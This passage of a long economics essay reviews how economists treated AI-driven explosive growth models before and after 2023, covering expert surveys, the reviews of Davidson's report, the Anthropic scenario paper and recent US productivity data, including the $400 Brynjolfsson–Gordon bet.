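where μ is a constant and u(t) is a fluctuation that averages zero over the long run. Growth can stay above or below μ for years, but the model assumes that it eventually returns. Even if someone fitted such a model to data in which growth kept accelerating, it would predict a constant long-run rate.

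The other common method projects labour, capital and technology separately. Most of these models assume that technology in the leading economies will keep improving at about its recent average rate. Almost all the projections also use only data from after 1900, when growth in those economies was steady. These choices are sensible for forecasting the next ten or twenty years, but a model that assumes steady technological progress can't provide evidence against an acceleration.

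Forecasters might have corrected for this by using their own judgement. In 2018 Christensen and his co-authors published a survey of experts chosen by their peers. Each expert gave a range for average annual growth in world output per person to 2100, including a 90th percentile, the rate they thought growth had a 10 percent chance of exceeding. The combined answers had a mean of 2.1 percent and a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. No expert's 90th percentile was above about 6 percent.

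The survey covered average growth over many decades, so a single decade of 30 percent growth would be a much less extreme result than a 30 percent average, which is about 25 standard deviations from the mean. Ten years of 30 percent growth and seventy years of 2 percent growth average about 5.1 percent a year, which is 2.7 standard deviations from the mean. A normal curve with the survey's mean and spread gives a result at least that high a probability of about 0.3 percent. This figure depends heavily on the shape of the curve, because nobody asked the experts about outcomes they considered less than 10 percent likely. It is safer to conclude that few of them, if any, thought even one decade of explosive growth had a 10 percent chance.

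Davidson considered this survey the strongest evidence from conventional forecasters against explosive growth, but he noted that the experts rated their own expertise at only 6 out of 10 on average. He also noted that the organisers showed them growth rates for 1900–2000, with no information about the longer acceleration or about advanced AI. The survey therefore shows that specialists expected steady growth, but not whether they had considered the argument for a takeoff and rejected it.

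### What the specialists told Davidson

Open Philanthropy published several reviews of Davidson's report, one of the main takeoff studies, and these reviews are the best evidence of how economists responded when they did consider the argument. Davidson's own conclusion was moderate. He put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30 percent, including the possibility that sufficiently capable AI never arrives, and at about 60 percent if machines could replace any worker. He gave about a 40 percent chance to growth near or below the bottom of its recent range, so he thought a slowdown somewhat more likely than explosive growth.

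Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, who had worked on the conditions for a takeoff with Aghion and Charles Jones, praised the report's balance but considered 30 percent growth "very unlikely". He objected first to Davidson's argument that because growth had already risen tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent, it could rise tenfold again. Benjamin Jones replied that if growth in the distant past was really 0.03 percent, it had risen a hundredfold, and the same reasoning would allow growth of 300 percent. He thought the past showed only that growth could rise by about 3 percentage points.

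Davidson accepted that the ratio was fragile, but imagined an economist in 1600 using Jones's argument. By then, growth had increased by about 0.3 percentage points, so that economist would have dismissed growth of 3 percent, which later happened. The example is a good reply to anyone who rules out 30 percent growth simply because it has never occurred, but it gives no reason to think such growth is likely.

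Jones also stressed how much the world would have to change. At 30 percent a year, income rises about a thousandfold in 25 years. Firms would have to replace almost all their equipment repeatedly, and the owners of the old equipment would try to stop them, as would workers whose skills became worthless. He pointed out that most people live in countries that have not fully adopted existing technology. This objection applies however intelligent the machines are, so it is harder to answer with a takeoff model.

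Davidson replied that some gains would need little new infrastructure. Digital experts could give everyone medical advice, teaching and legal help, for example. Jones expected the price of such services to collapse and their share of the economy to shrink, leaving growth to depend on whatever machines still did badly. He calculated that if AI became infinitely productive in half of all tasks, income per person would rise by only 50 percent. Davidson got a fourfold increase from a standard formula:

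output = (½ × a^(−½) + ½ × b^(−½))^(−2)

Here a is productivity in the tasks that AI does and b is productivity in the rest, and both start at 1. As a becomes infinite, the first term disappears, which leaves (½)^(−2) = 4. The powers correspond to an elasticity of substitution of two thirds. The same formula gives Jones's figure if the elasticity is about 0.37. But even a fourfold increase would support 30 percent annual growth for only a little over five years, so both estimates rule out a long explosion unless the remaining tasks are automated.

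By the end of the exchange, Jones and Davidson were closer to agreement. Jones accepted that a limited period of 30 percent growth, such as a decade, was more plausible than he had first suggested, because his strongest examples assumed that the growth would last much longer. Davidson agreed that political resistance could delay such growth significantly, but he thought that once one country had automated its economy, others would follow.

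Anton Korinek was more sympathetic in *Comments on GWP Growth*, his review of an earlier draft. He thought economists should take accelerating growth seriously, at least over periods that matter to people now alive. He mainly objected to extrapolating from patterns that nobody fully understands. For example, living things stayed microscopic for billions of years and then grew much larger, up to the dinosaurs. A forecaster who extended that curve could have predicted animals tall enough to grasp the Moon.

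Korinek also questioned whether a takeoff would show up in GDP. He imagined an island of people who sell oil to an island of AIs and buy services in return. The AI economy might double every year, but measured human income might barely grow if those services were a small part of what people consumed and the AIs also drove up the price of energy. Korinek called this one of his central scenarios. If he is right, economists who watch only GDP could overlook a takeoff.

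Neither reviewer challenged the central result that growth can accelerate if machines can replace people throughout the economy. They doubted that this condition would hold and disagreed with Davidson about what else might slow growth. In 2021 Jones did not think machine learning was anywhere near taking over general cognitive work, a judgement that has held up much less well than his points about infrastructure and politics. Both men already worked on AI and growth, so their reviews can't explain why other economists paid little attention to the models. The reviews do rule out the explanation that specialists had found a simple mistake in the models.

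### Failed predictions and unusual publishers

Economists also had reason to be suspicious of predictions about automation. In 1960 Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted that machines would soon be able to replace all human labour. Gordon argued against sudden change by pointing to the job growth that followed Frey and Osborne's more recent forecast. His doubts are documented, but it is conjecture that such failures put off the profession as a whole. Leading economists, however, revived Hansen's forecast of stagnation even though it had failed just as badly after 1945.

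Another possible explanation is that academic economics rewards measurement more than speculation. The panel's comments fit this view. Michael Greenstone, for example, gave no opinion because he was "unaware of any serious evidence" on which to base one. Nordhaus's tests for a singularity also fit, since they relied on official statistics. But these examples show what individual economists found persuasive. Establishing what the profession rewards would require evidence from journal submissions or academic hiring, so this explanation is plausible but also largely conjecture.

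Much of the takeoff work also appeared where few economists would look. Hanson circulated his models as working papers, and Yudkowsky wrote a technical report for MIRI. Roodman and Davidson worked for a grant-maker that wanted to know how soon transformative AI might arrive so it could decide what to fund. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* introduces Davidson's study as the work of a leading funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources. Some academics may have trusted the study less for that reason.

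However, the stagnation debate also took place largely outside journals. Cowen published an e-book, Summers gave a speech, and Bernanke replied in a series of blog posts. The place of publication therefore can't by itself explain why most economists followed this debate and not the takeoff models. Economists would read a blog post by Summers or Bernanke because of the offices they had held, an advantage that Hanson and Yudkowsky did not have.

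### Was the neglect reasonable?

Steady or slow growth was the sensible forecast for the 2010s. The takeoff models required machines that could do nearly all human work, and no such machines existed. Nordhaus had looked for early signs of a takeoff in the national accounts and found little. Korinek pointed out that economists could not use past growth to predict when such machines would arrive, and an economist in 2015 had no special knowledge of when computer scientists would succeed in building them.

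This defence is weaker for forecasts to 2100. Economists were already publishing such forecasts, and climate researchers relied on them. If views about innovation over the next century are pure speculation, forecasters should allow for a wide range of outcomes, including very fast growth. Yet the combined answers to the 2018 survey implied an 80 percent chance that growth would average between 0.6 and 3.5 percent.

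How much a small chance of a takeoff should have mattered depends on how much extra income is worth to people who are already rich. Suppose an economist had seen a 1 percent chance that output would grow 30 percent a year for thirty years, and a 99 percent chance that it would grow 2 percent a year. Expected output after thirty years would be about 28 times its starting level, compared with 1.8 times without the chance of a takeoff. That average exaggerates the benefit because it does not adjust for the lower value of an extra dollar to richer people. If σ in the Ramsey rule is 1, the small chance is worth about as much as an extra 0.24 percentage points of growth every year, slightly more than the 0.2 points Gordon subtracted for education. If σ is 2, it is worth only about 0.03 points.

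So the prospect of great wealth alone does not show that economists made a serious mistake, but the possible harms make the case stronger. A takeoff in which most people lost their income would matter a great deal even if it were unlikely, and more so at the higher value of σ, which gives losses more weight. Economists could have studied how AI might affect wages, ownership and growth without knowing when it would arrive. Aghion and his co-authors had shown that standard growth theory was enough to begin this work, but few economists did it in the 2010s.

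Poll organisers could also have asked about faster growth. The Kent Clark Center later asked its panel whether ten years of using AI would substantially raise growth in income per person over the following two decades.

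## How did economists change their positions after 2023?

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within a few months many of the economists in the stagnation debate were commenting on AI. Their views of the technology and of growth often changed independently. Several decided that machines had become far more capable than expected but still forecast growth of 2 or 3 percent a year. A few also took jobs or board seats at AI companies, which gave them better information about the technology but also an incentive to consider it important.

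### Gordon, Cowen and Summers

Gordon changed his position least. In March 2025, he said of AI, "It's not going to be a revolution," in Marketplace's *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom*. He expected AI to raise productivity, but by less than electricity or computers had. Growth had been modest for twenty years despite smartphones and apps, which he called minor compared with replacing horses with lorries. He also doubted that AI could automate enough workplace tasks to change the whole economy much, though he added that he would be happy if AI surprised him. He had made the same argument in the 2010s with older examples, and his forecast to 2040 already allowed for some gains from AI. But he was talking about the systems of early 2025, so the interview doesn't show what he thinks of the much stronger ones of late 2026.

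Cowen changed his view of AI's abilities but hardly changed his view of its effect on growth. In 2015 he had called AI slightly overhyped. In April 2025, when OpenAI released its o3 model, he wrote on Marginal Revolution that he considered it artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine about as capable as a person across most intellectual work. Yet that year he expected AI to add only about half a percentage point to annual growth. According to TBPN Digest's *Tyler Cowen* (2026), he gave the same figure in January 2026 because he thinks about half the economy, including government, universities and health care, resists change.

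An extra half a percentage point of annual growth would, after thirty years, make the economy about 16 percent larger than growth of 2 percent would. It is also about a third of the slowdown in American productivity growth between the dot-com years and the decade after 2005. But in 2015 Cowen thought self-driving cars alone might add a few tenths of a point, so deciding that AGI had arrived barely raised his estimate of how much AI would add to growth.

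His co-blogger, Alex Tabarrok, published a post on the singularity in September 2026, but it does not show that he had changed his own position. Apart from its title and a line of introduction, *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok, 2026) consists entirely of a passage by Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had worked on safety at OpenAI for two years. Aaronson wrote that the singularity had already started but was "wildly unevenly distributed". He no longer expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem, though he still unloaded his own dishwasher. He was referring to that autumn's mathematical results, including a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. He also conceded that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes.

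Tabarrok evidently thought the passage important, but he added no opinion or forecast of his own. Aaronson's claim is also about what machines can do, whereas Nordhaus had defined an economic singularity by a steep rise in growth. The passage contains no claim that such a rise has begun.

Summers changed his position more than Gordon or Cowen did, at least about the long run. He joined OpenAI's board in November 2023. In March 2024 he said that over a generation AI could be the biggest economic event since the industrial revolution, and that it might replace almost all human labour. But he did not expect a productivity miracle within three to five years, and pointed to the J-curve, whose name he had suggested. He resigned from the board in November 2025 for reasons unconnected with AI.

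His seat on the board is a reason to discount his praise of the technology, but he had compared ChatGPT with the printing press and electricity in late 2022, almost a year before he joined. His new view is also hard to reconcile with his account of secular stagnation. He had blamed weak investment partly on the fact that leading companies such as Facebook needed little capital. Companies that train AI models need enormous data centres, so if AI is as important as Summers now believes, one source of weak demand has reversed.

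### Three forecasts of delay

In a *New York Times* column at the end of March 2023, Krugman accepted that the new language models might eventually have large economic effects, but argued from the history of electricity and computers that these would take longer than most people expected. He thought they would probably come in the 2030s. In 2025 he compared the boom in AI investment with the technology bubble of the late 1990s, a judgement about spending and share prices that is compatible with large benefits later. His position had changed little, since he had blamed the weak growth of the 2010s mainly on demand and had never claimed that invention was over.

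Brynjolfsson had always expected digital technology to raise productivity, but he came to expect the gains sooner and to discuss more capable machines. In 2019 he and his co-authors estimated the gains from driverless lorries and automated call centres. In March 2025 he told Marketplace that customer service agents using a language model had become up to 34 percent more productive, and that gains of this size within a few months were the biggest he had ever seen. He expects the gains from AI to arrive much faster than those from electricity did, because people can use AI without special equipment or skills.

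In February 2026 Brynjolfsson announced that the rise in productivity had become visible in the national data. He also has a commercial interest, as a co-founder of Workhelix, which advises businesses on adopting AI. Others disagreed. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's remark and said that AI was "everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (quoted by Fortune (2026)).

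Robin Hanson built some of the first takeoff models but now argues against a fast takeoff. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where GPT means general purpose technology, he predicts that AI will need decades to have an economic effect large enough to show up in GDP growth or in the share of people who work. He gives the familiar reason that firms first have to reorganise, as they did for steam, electricity and personal computers. The post dates from about 2025, judging by a reader's comment that values OpenAI at $300 billion.

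Hanson also draws on his own experience. He left graduate school in 1984 to work on AI, and says he "gullibly" swallowed the hype of the time. He counts four booms since 1900 in which share prices and enthusiasm for automation rose together, and he expects the present one to end in a bust like those of 1929, 1973 and 2000. Three completed cycles are a thin basis for a forecast, and he says he is not following the technical details as closely as he did in the 1980s. This matters more than it would for an ordinary general purpose technology, because his own model of machine intelligence depends on computers becoming cheap enough to replace people, and someone who is not watching the technology closely could miss when that happens.

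He has kept that model and changed only his timeline. He still thinks transformative AI will probably arrive eventually, unless a falling population stops innovation first. In 1998 his median projection had the faster growth mode beginning around 2025, but he now expects any large effect to be decades away.

### Acemoglu's small number

Daron Acemoglu of MIT had sided against the stagnationists in the Chicago poll, but in the 2020s he became the best-known sceptic of an AI takeoff. By 2024 the usual question was whether AI would speed up growth, and someone could easily doubt that while also doubting that growth had to slow.

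Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity has barely changed since he first published it. In 2024 he calculated that AI would add about 0.07 percentage points a year to TFP growth, according to the literature review in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). In a June 2026 interview with Lichtenberg, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse* (2026), he put the gain at 0.55 percent over a decade. He expected firms to automate only about 5 percent of tasks profitably in the near term, which would raise GDP by 1 or 1.5 percent. Earlier that year he gave an interview titled *AI Is Not Improving Productivity* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2026).

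Unlike Cowen, Acemoglu bases his forecast partly on doubts about AI's capabilities. He told Lichtenberg that very large productivity gains from automation would need "something close to AGI", and he doubted that AGI was near because current models do badly on too many aspects of real work. He therefore accepts that much more capable AI would change his forecast, whereas Cowen's already assumes AGI. Someone who thinks the systems of late 2026 are close to AGI has a reason to reject Acemoglu's estimate, but would still have to answer Cowen's point about hospitals and government offices.

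### From growth theory to Anthropic

Two economists went to work for Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, but both had already taken the idea of a takeoff seriously for years. Anton Korinek, who reviewed Davidson's report in 2021, switched his research from financial crises to AI as early as 2015, according to Cole's *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously* (2026). By September 2026 he was leading research at Anthropic, and warned that fully automating AI research could set off explosive growth within three years.

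Charles Jones had set out the mathematics of an economic singularity with Aghion and Benjamin Jones before large language models existed. He is cautious in his latest paper on the subject, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). He argues that tasks machines can't yet do act as weak links, so most of the gains won't come until machines can do almost everything. If that happens, he thinks American growth might exceed 5 percent a year. He thinks growth could accelerate sharply or continue as usual over the next 25 to 30 years, and expects something in between.

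According to the author's note in *AI与我们的经济未来* (Jones, 2026), a Chinese translation of the journal version, Anthropic first approached Jones after the article was finished and in proofs. He went on leave from Stanford and became a paid Anthropic employee on 30 June 2026. The job therefore can't have influenced the article, though it may affect what he writes afterwards.

Jones also took on a government role. Kevin Warsh, who became chairman of the Federal Reserve in May 2026, chose him to co-lead a task force on how AI and other technologies will affect productivity and jobs. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* names the other leaders as Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, and Asha Sharma, who runs Microsoft's gaming unit. All three leaders have ties to companies that build or finance AI. They may well give the central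 bank good advice on AI and productivity, but their firms gain if others believe in a boom.

In September 2026 Korinek, Jones and three colleagues at the Anthropic Institute, Anthropic's research arm, published *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. Their model divides work into tasks, each done by a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. As AI improves, machines take over more office and professional tasks, output rises, and displaced workers look for jobs elsewhere. The growth and unemployment rates in the table come partly from *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), in which the Cambridge economist Diane Coyle criticises the exercise.

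| Scenario for 2030 | GDP compared with no AI | GDP growth, percent a year | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 1.6 percent higher | 2.4 | 0.1 points higher |
| Substantial | 8.3 percent higher | 5.4 | between the other two |
| Extreme | 32 percent higher | 15.4 | 12 percent |

In the extreme scenario, machines do almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 percent. Wages end up 11.5 percent lower in cognitive jobs than they would have been without AI, and 34 percent higher in all other jobs, such as building work.

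Growth in these scenarios has a different source than in the takeoff models. The 15 percent comes from machines taking over a lot of existing work in a few years, much like the temporary burst that Erdil and Besiroglu described. Machines also speed up research, but this adds less than 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030 even in the extreme case, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues point out that their model leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation and can't produce a singularity. The paper also stops at 2030, largely because it excludes rapid progress in robots.

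The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios and says they are not predictions, so it gives no reason to expect 15 percent growth. A newspaper could easily report the extreme case as Anthropic's forecast. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested growth of 10 to 15 percent a year, so the extreme scenario works out what his view would require but is not independent evidence for it.

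Coyle objects that nearly all economic studies of AI focus on how much more people could produce, and few address what the extra output would be for. In her view, growth comes from meeting people's needs, so a technology that only makes existing work cheaper may not transform much. She compares the extreme scenario with the growth that took China from poverty to advanced technology in 25 years. The comparison is too generous, since China averaged closer to 10 percent a year in its best decades. Her main objection is reasonable, and Korinek and colleagues concede part of it by acknowledging that their model leaves out the fall in spending that might follow large job losses.

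### Sixteen papers on an assumption

In September 2025 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), the main network of academic economists in the United States, held a conference on AI at Stanford. The papers came out a year later as *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek, 2026). At an NBER conference in 2017, economists had mostly discussed narrow systems that make predictions, though Aghion and his co-authors also presented their growth models. For the 2025 conference, the organisers asked everyone to assume a far more powerful technology.

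*Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek) reproduces the editors' instructions to contributors. The editors told them to "suspend disbelief" and assume what Amodei calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, meaning millions of systems at least as good as the brightest people in nearly every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times faster. Contributors then had to work out how this would affect their own part of economics.

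Several of the sixteen papers relate to growth. Benjamin Jones, who had told Davidson that 30 percent growth was very unlikely, argues that experiments, regulators and slow adoption would limit innovation even if intelligence were unlimited. Pascual Restrepo finds that in the long run labour's share of income would approach zero and wages would approach the cost of the computing power needed to do the same work. Joseph Stiglitz, who had debated secular stagnation with Summers in 2018, and Màxim Ventura-Bolet present a model in which AI spreads information so well that people lose the incentive to produce it. In his baseline case, Charles Jones estimates that society should spend about 16 percent of GDP a year on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, and he thinks the right figure probably exceeds 1 percent.

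Because the authors were following instructions, the volume isn't evidence that they expect such machines. It does show that well-known economists will now spend a year on the question, which few did in the 2010s. The people who set the assignment were not neutral. Korinek has since gone to Anthropic, Brynjolfsson has his company, and Microsoft is one of two sponsors of the NBER initiative behind the conference. The papers still reach a wide range of conclusions, including some unwelcome to AI companies. Susan Athey and Fiona Scott Morton, for example, warn that dominant AI suppliers could leave importing countries worse off.

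In November 2026, Oded Galor of Brown University went further and compared the coming change from AI with the invention of farming and the industrial revolution. *The Third Great Transition* (Galor, 2026) applies the approach of his unified growth theory, which tries to explain within a single model why incomes stagnated for thousands of years and then took off.

Galor's model explains why productivity growth might look normal until shortly before a takeoff. AI helps innovation less and less as it advances relative to the rest of technology, so the two end up growing at the same rate and productivity growth stays steady. But AI keeps improving in absolute terms, and once it reaches a certain level, it can innovate without people. The economy then moves either to a much higher steady growth rate or to growth that accelerates forever. If AI's capability were a third of the required level and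 grew 2 percent a year, it would reach that level after 55 years, and productivity growth would stay steady until then.

This is a useful reply to Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity, but it is also a worrying property in a theory. If Galor predicts steady growth both for an economy heading towards a takeoff and for one that never gets there, productivity statistics can't help anyone choose between his theory and Gordon's. Evidence would have to come from AI itself, for example from how much research it can do without human help. Galor has not changed sides, since he was not part of the earlier argument. Still, it is a sign of how far the discussion has moved that an established growth theorist now says an unprecedented transformation is destined to happen.

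Official forecasters changed their positions much less. In February 2026 the Congressional Budget Office included a productivity gain from AI in its baseline for the first time, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS considers this premature and worries that the government is already counting on tax revenue from a boom that may not exist.

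### What 69 economists predicted

The best evidence about less famous economists comes from a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran between October 2025 and February 2026. Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from companies and 25 from policy organisations), 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The questions covered GDP, TFP, work and inequality in 2030 and 2050, and the likely effects of six policies. The survey took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

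Respondents first forecast what they expected to happen. They then repeated the forecasts under three scenarios for AI's capabilities by 2030, and gave each scenario a probability. In the slow scenario, AI is a good assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

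On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. The superforecasters gave the slow scenario a higher probability, 45 percent. The public gave the slow scenario 41 percent and the rapid one 18 percent, both slightly more than the economists did. The table shows the median forecasts of average American GDP growth over the five years before each date.

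| Group | 2030, expected | 2030, rapid scenario | 2050, expected | 2050, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| AI experts | 2.5 | 3.7 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| General public | 2.4 | 3.5 | 2.8 | 4.5 |

The economists were more optimistic than most official and private forecasters, who typically expected annual GDP growth of 2.0 percent in the medium run and 1.7 percent in the long run. But GDP had grown 2.4 percent a year over the five years to 2025, so forecasting 2.5 percent mostly means expecting recent growth to continue.

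For the rapid scenario, in which machines beat people at most things by 2030, the economists predicted growth of 3.5 percent a year twenty years later. The United States last had a decade of faster growth in 1992–2001. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* calculates that this would make the economy 25 percent larger in 2050 than in the economists' ordinary forecast. In the takeoff models, machines that can do nearly all human work produce growth many times higher than 3.5 percent. The median economist gave growth in the rapid scenario a 10 percent chance of exceeding 7 percent.

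In their written comments, economists mentioned the slow spread of earlier technologies, an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Several pointed out that no developed economy has ever sustained double-digit growth. This precedent is weaker evidence here than in an ordinary forecast, because no economy has ever had the machines described in the rapid scenario.

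Karger and colleagues also found that most of the experts' disagreement over the long run came from different views about the effects of very capable AI, rather than about how capable AI would become. This supports treating capability and growth as separate questions, so impressive new models may not resolve much of the disagreement. The survey closed before AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Respondents might now give the rapid scenario a higher probability, but the economists' answers imply a median forecast of only about 3.5 percent for 2050 even if that scenario were certain.

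The institute describes its sample as "69 leading economists", but only two came from its list of well-known names, such as Nobel laureates. Another 43 worked on growth and technology, and 24 on AI. Of the 4,866 experts invited in all categories, 147 (3 percent) finished the survey. They were younger and more often European than those who did not, so the study weights the economists' answers to correct for this. People who agree to spend a day forecasting the effects of AI may still be unusually interested in it. Coefficient Giving paid for the survey, as it had for Davidson's and Roodman's work on takeoffs, but the results give little support to predictions of explosive growth.

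### Converts and newcomers

Few of the famous economists of the 2010s changed their minds about growth. Cowen came to think much more highly of AI, and Summers came to think it might transform the economy within a generation. Gordon and Acemoglu kept their positions. Philippe Aghion, who had helped work out the conditions for a singularity, estimated with Simon Bunel in 2024 that AI would add between 0.5 and 1.3 percentage points a year to TFP growth. They thought the boost would probably be temporary unless machines also took over the production of ideas, which is roughly what his earlier models implied.

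The range of opinion widened mainly because other people joined the debate, such as Ben Moll and Alex Imas. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026), they describe themselves as extremely bullish on AI and think that an explosion in its capabilities is already under way. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. They appear as sceptics because they are arguing against forecasts of 30 percent and more from people in the AI industry. In 2014 the same forecast would have been far outside the range that Gordon and his critics were debating.

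The next table puts the main forecasts on one scale. Acemoglu and Cowen forecast only what AI would add, so the table adds their estimates to an assumed 2 percent a year of growth without AI. Acemoglu's gain is spread over ten years.

| Forecaster | GDP growth, percent a year | Years for the economy to double |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, June 2026 | about 2.1 | 33 |
| Cowen, January 2026 | 2.5 | 28 |
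| Median economist in the survey | 2.5 | 28 |
| Median economist, rapid scenario for 2030 | 3.3 | 21 |
| Moll and Imas, September 2026 | 4 to 5 | 14 to 18 |
| Amodei, 2026 | 10 to 15 | 5 to 7 |

None of the economists in the table expects explosive growth, and the only double-digit forecast comes from Amodei, the head of an AI company. He knows more about forthcoming models than the others do. But the survey suggests that the main uncertainty is how capable machines would affect an economy, and his job gives him less of an advantage on that question.

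Some commentators had been thinking about a singularity for a long time and saw little reason to revise their views. In November 2026 the Australian economist John Quiggin republished his 2005 review of a book by Kurzweil, and wrote that most of it still applied. In *The singularity and the knife-edge* (Quiggin, 2026), he argues that much depends on how buyers respond as computing gets cheaper. If its price halves and people buy twice as much, total spending and the industry's share of the economy stay the same, which Quiggin says is roughly what has happened for decades. The share grows only if people buy more than twice as much. He thinks AI is slightly more likely to transform a few fields, such as programming and mathematics, than to take over the economy, but admits that nobody can be sure.

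In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith reports that discussions of AI safety in San Francisco are nearly all about whether machines will soon start to improve themselves rapidly. He increasingly doubts that this is the right question. Ten years earlier, an economics blogger would have had little reason to make this argument, because few readers were thinking about Good's intelligence explosion.

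Labour economists also seem to have started taking large effects seriously without forecasting them. According to a press report quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), most economists still saw little evidence that AI was disrupting the job market, but were starting to take seriously the possibility that it soon could.

The surveys of 2014, 2018 and 2026 asked different people different questions, so it is hard to say more exactly how many people changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute has set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which surveys the same economists, computer scientists and other experts every month for three years. If individual economists are raising their growth forecasts as AI improves, the panel's results should show it.

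## Has productivity growth since 2020 refuted the stagnationists?

In 2016 Gordon forecast that American output per hour would grow 1.2 percent a year until 2040. So far in the 2020s it has grown almost twice as fast. In its release of 8 December 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts productivity growth in nonfarm business at 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, with output growing 2.7 percent a year and hours worked 0.4 percent. Productivity grew 1.5 percent a year over the 2007–2019 business cycle.

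Productivity grew much faster in the latest quarter, at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since the summer of 2020. Single quarters are too erratic to mean much, and growth over the whole year was 2.4 percent. The average since 1947 is 2.2 percent, so the 2020s look like a return to normal postwar growth, below the rate of close to 3 percent in the dot-com years.

Manufacturing productivity growth has barely picked up, rising from 0.1 percent a year in the previous cycle to 0.3 percent since 2019. The Bureau calculates manufacturing output by a different method, so these figures aren't strictly comparable with those for the wider economy, but most of the overall improvement must have come from services, where output is harder to measure.

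### The bet between Brynjolfsson and Gordon

Early in the decade, Brynjolfsson and Gordon bet $400 on productivity growth through Long Bets, a website that registers public wagers. Andrew McAfee, Brynjolfsson's co-author on *The Second Machine Age*, quotes the terms in *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, on the geekway newsletter. Brynjolfsson wins if productivity growth in private nonfarm business averages more than 1.8 percent a year from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. (This sector differs from the Bureau's quarterly series mainly by leaving out government enterprises such as the Postal Service.)

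Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s, so it would have to rise by more than 60 percent. Brynjolfsson expected AI to cause that increase, after a delay. Gordon conceded, according to *The coming productivity growth* (irvingwb, 2021), that the pandemic would raise productivity a little by making firms adopt digital ways of working sooner. Marketplace reported in March 2025 that Brynjolfsson was ahead.

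His lead is now large. Measured from the last quarter of 2019, the bet covers ten years, of which 6.75 have passed and 3.25 remain. Gordon wins only if growth in the remaining time is no more than

(1.018^10 / 1.023^6.75)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 0.8 percent a year

The terms allow two slightly different readings. If the average covers all forty quarterly growth rates of the decade, the starting level is that of late 2019, as above. If it compares the level in the first quarter of 2020 with that in the last quarter of 2029, it covers only 39 quarters of growth, and the result depends on a starting quarter in which the pandemic had just begun to close businesses. The table uses assumed levels for early 2020 to show how much the choice of reading could matter.

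| Starting level | Fastest remaining growth at which Gordon wins, percent a year |
|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2019 | 0.8 |
| First quarter of 2020, if 1 percent higher than late 2019 | 0.9 |
| First quarter of 2020, if the same as late 2019 | 0.6 |
| First quarter of 2020, if 1 percent lower than late 2019 | 0.3 |

On any of these readings, Gordon wins only if productivity growth is slower from now on than it was in the 2010s. Even if growth matched his long-run forecast of 1.2 percent, the average for the decade would be about 1.9 percent and he would lose. He could still win if there is a bad recession, since productivity growth can vary widely over a period as short as three years.

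### Pandemic distortions and revised data

Productivity jumped in 2020 and then fell back. Much of this came from changes in who was working. Suppose 80 percent of hours go to jobs that produce $100 an hour, and 20 percent to jobs, such as waiting tables, that produce $40. The average is $88. If a lockdown halves the hours in the second group, the average rises to about $93, a gain of 6 percent, even though output per hour in each job is unchanged. The average returns to $88 when those hours are restored.

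In *Understanding AI and Productivity*, an August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Chad Syverson considers this rise and fall mostly spurious. But he finds that productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, after the distortion had ended. That is close to the rate since 2019, so the pandemic's effect on the statistics can't account for the faster growth.

The pandemic may also have had real effects. Syverson notes that people changed jobs more often and started more businesses as the economy reopened, and that this coincided with the start of the acceleration. Workers who move to more productive firms raise output per hour without any new technology.

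Revisions are another reason for caution. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its estimate of productivity growth over the year to 2.4 percent within weeks of publishing *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which used preliminary data for the third quarter of 2026. Mutikani (2026), in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*, attributes the change to an upward revision of GDP growth from an annual rate of 3.4 percent to 4.3 percent. The productivity revision lowered the growth rate that Gordon needs by about 0.1 percentage points, and later revisions could raise it again.

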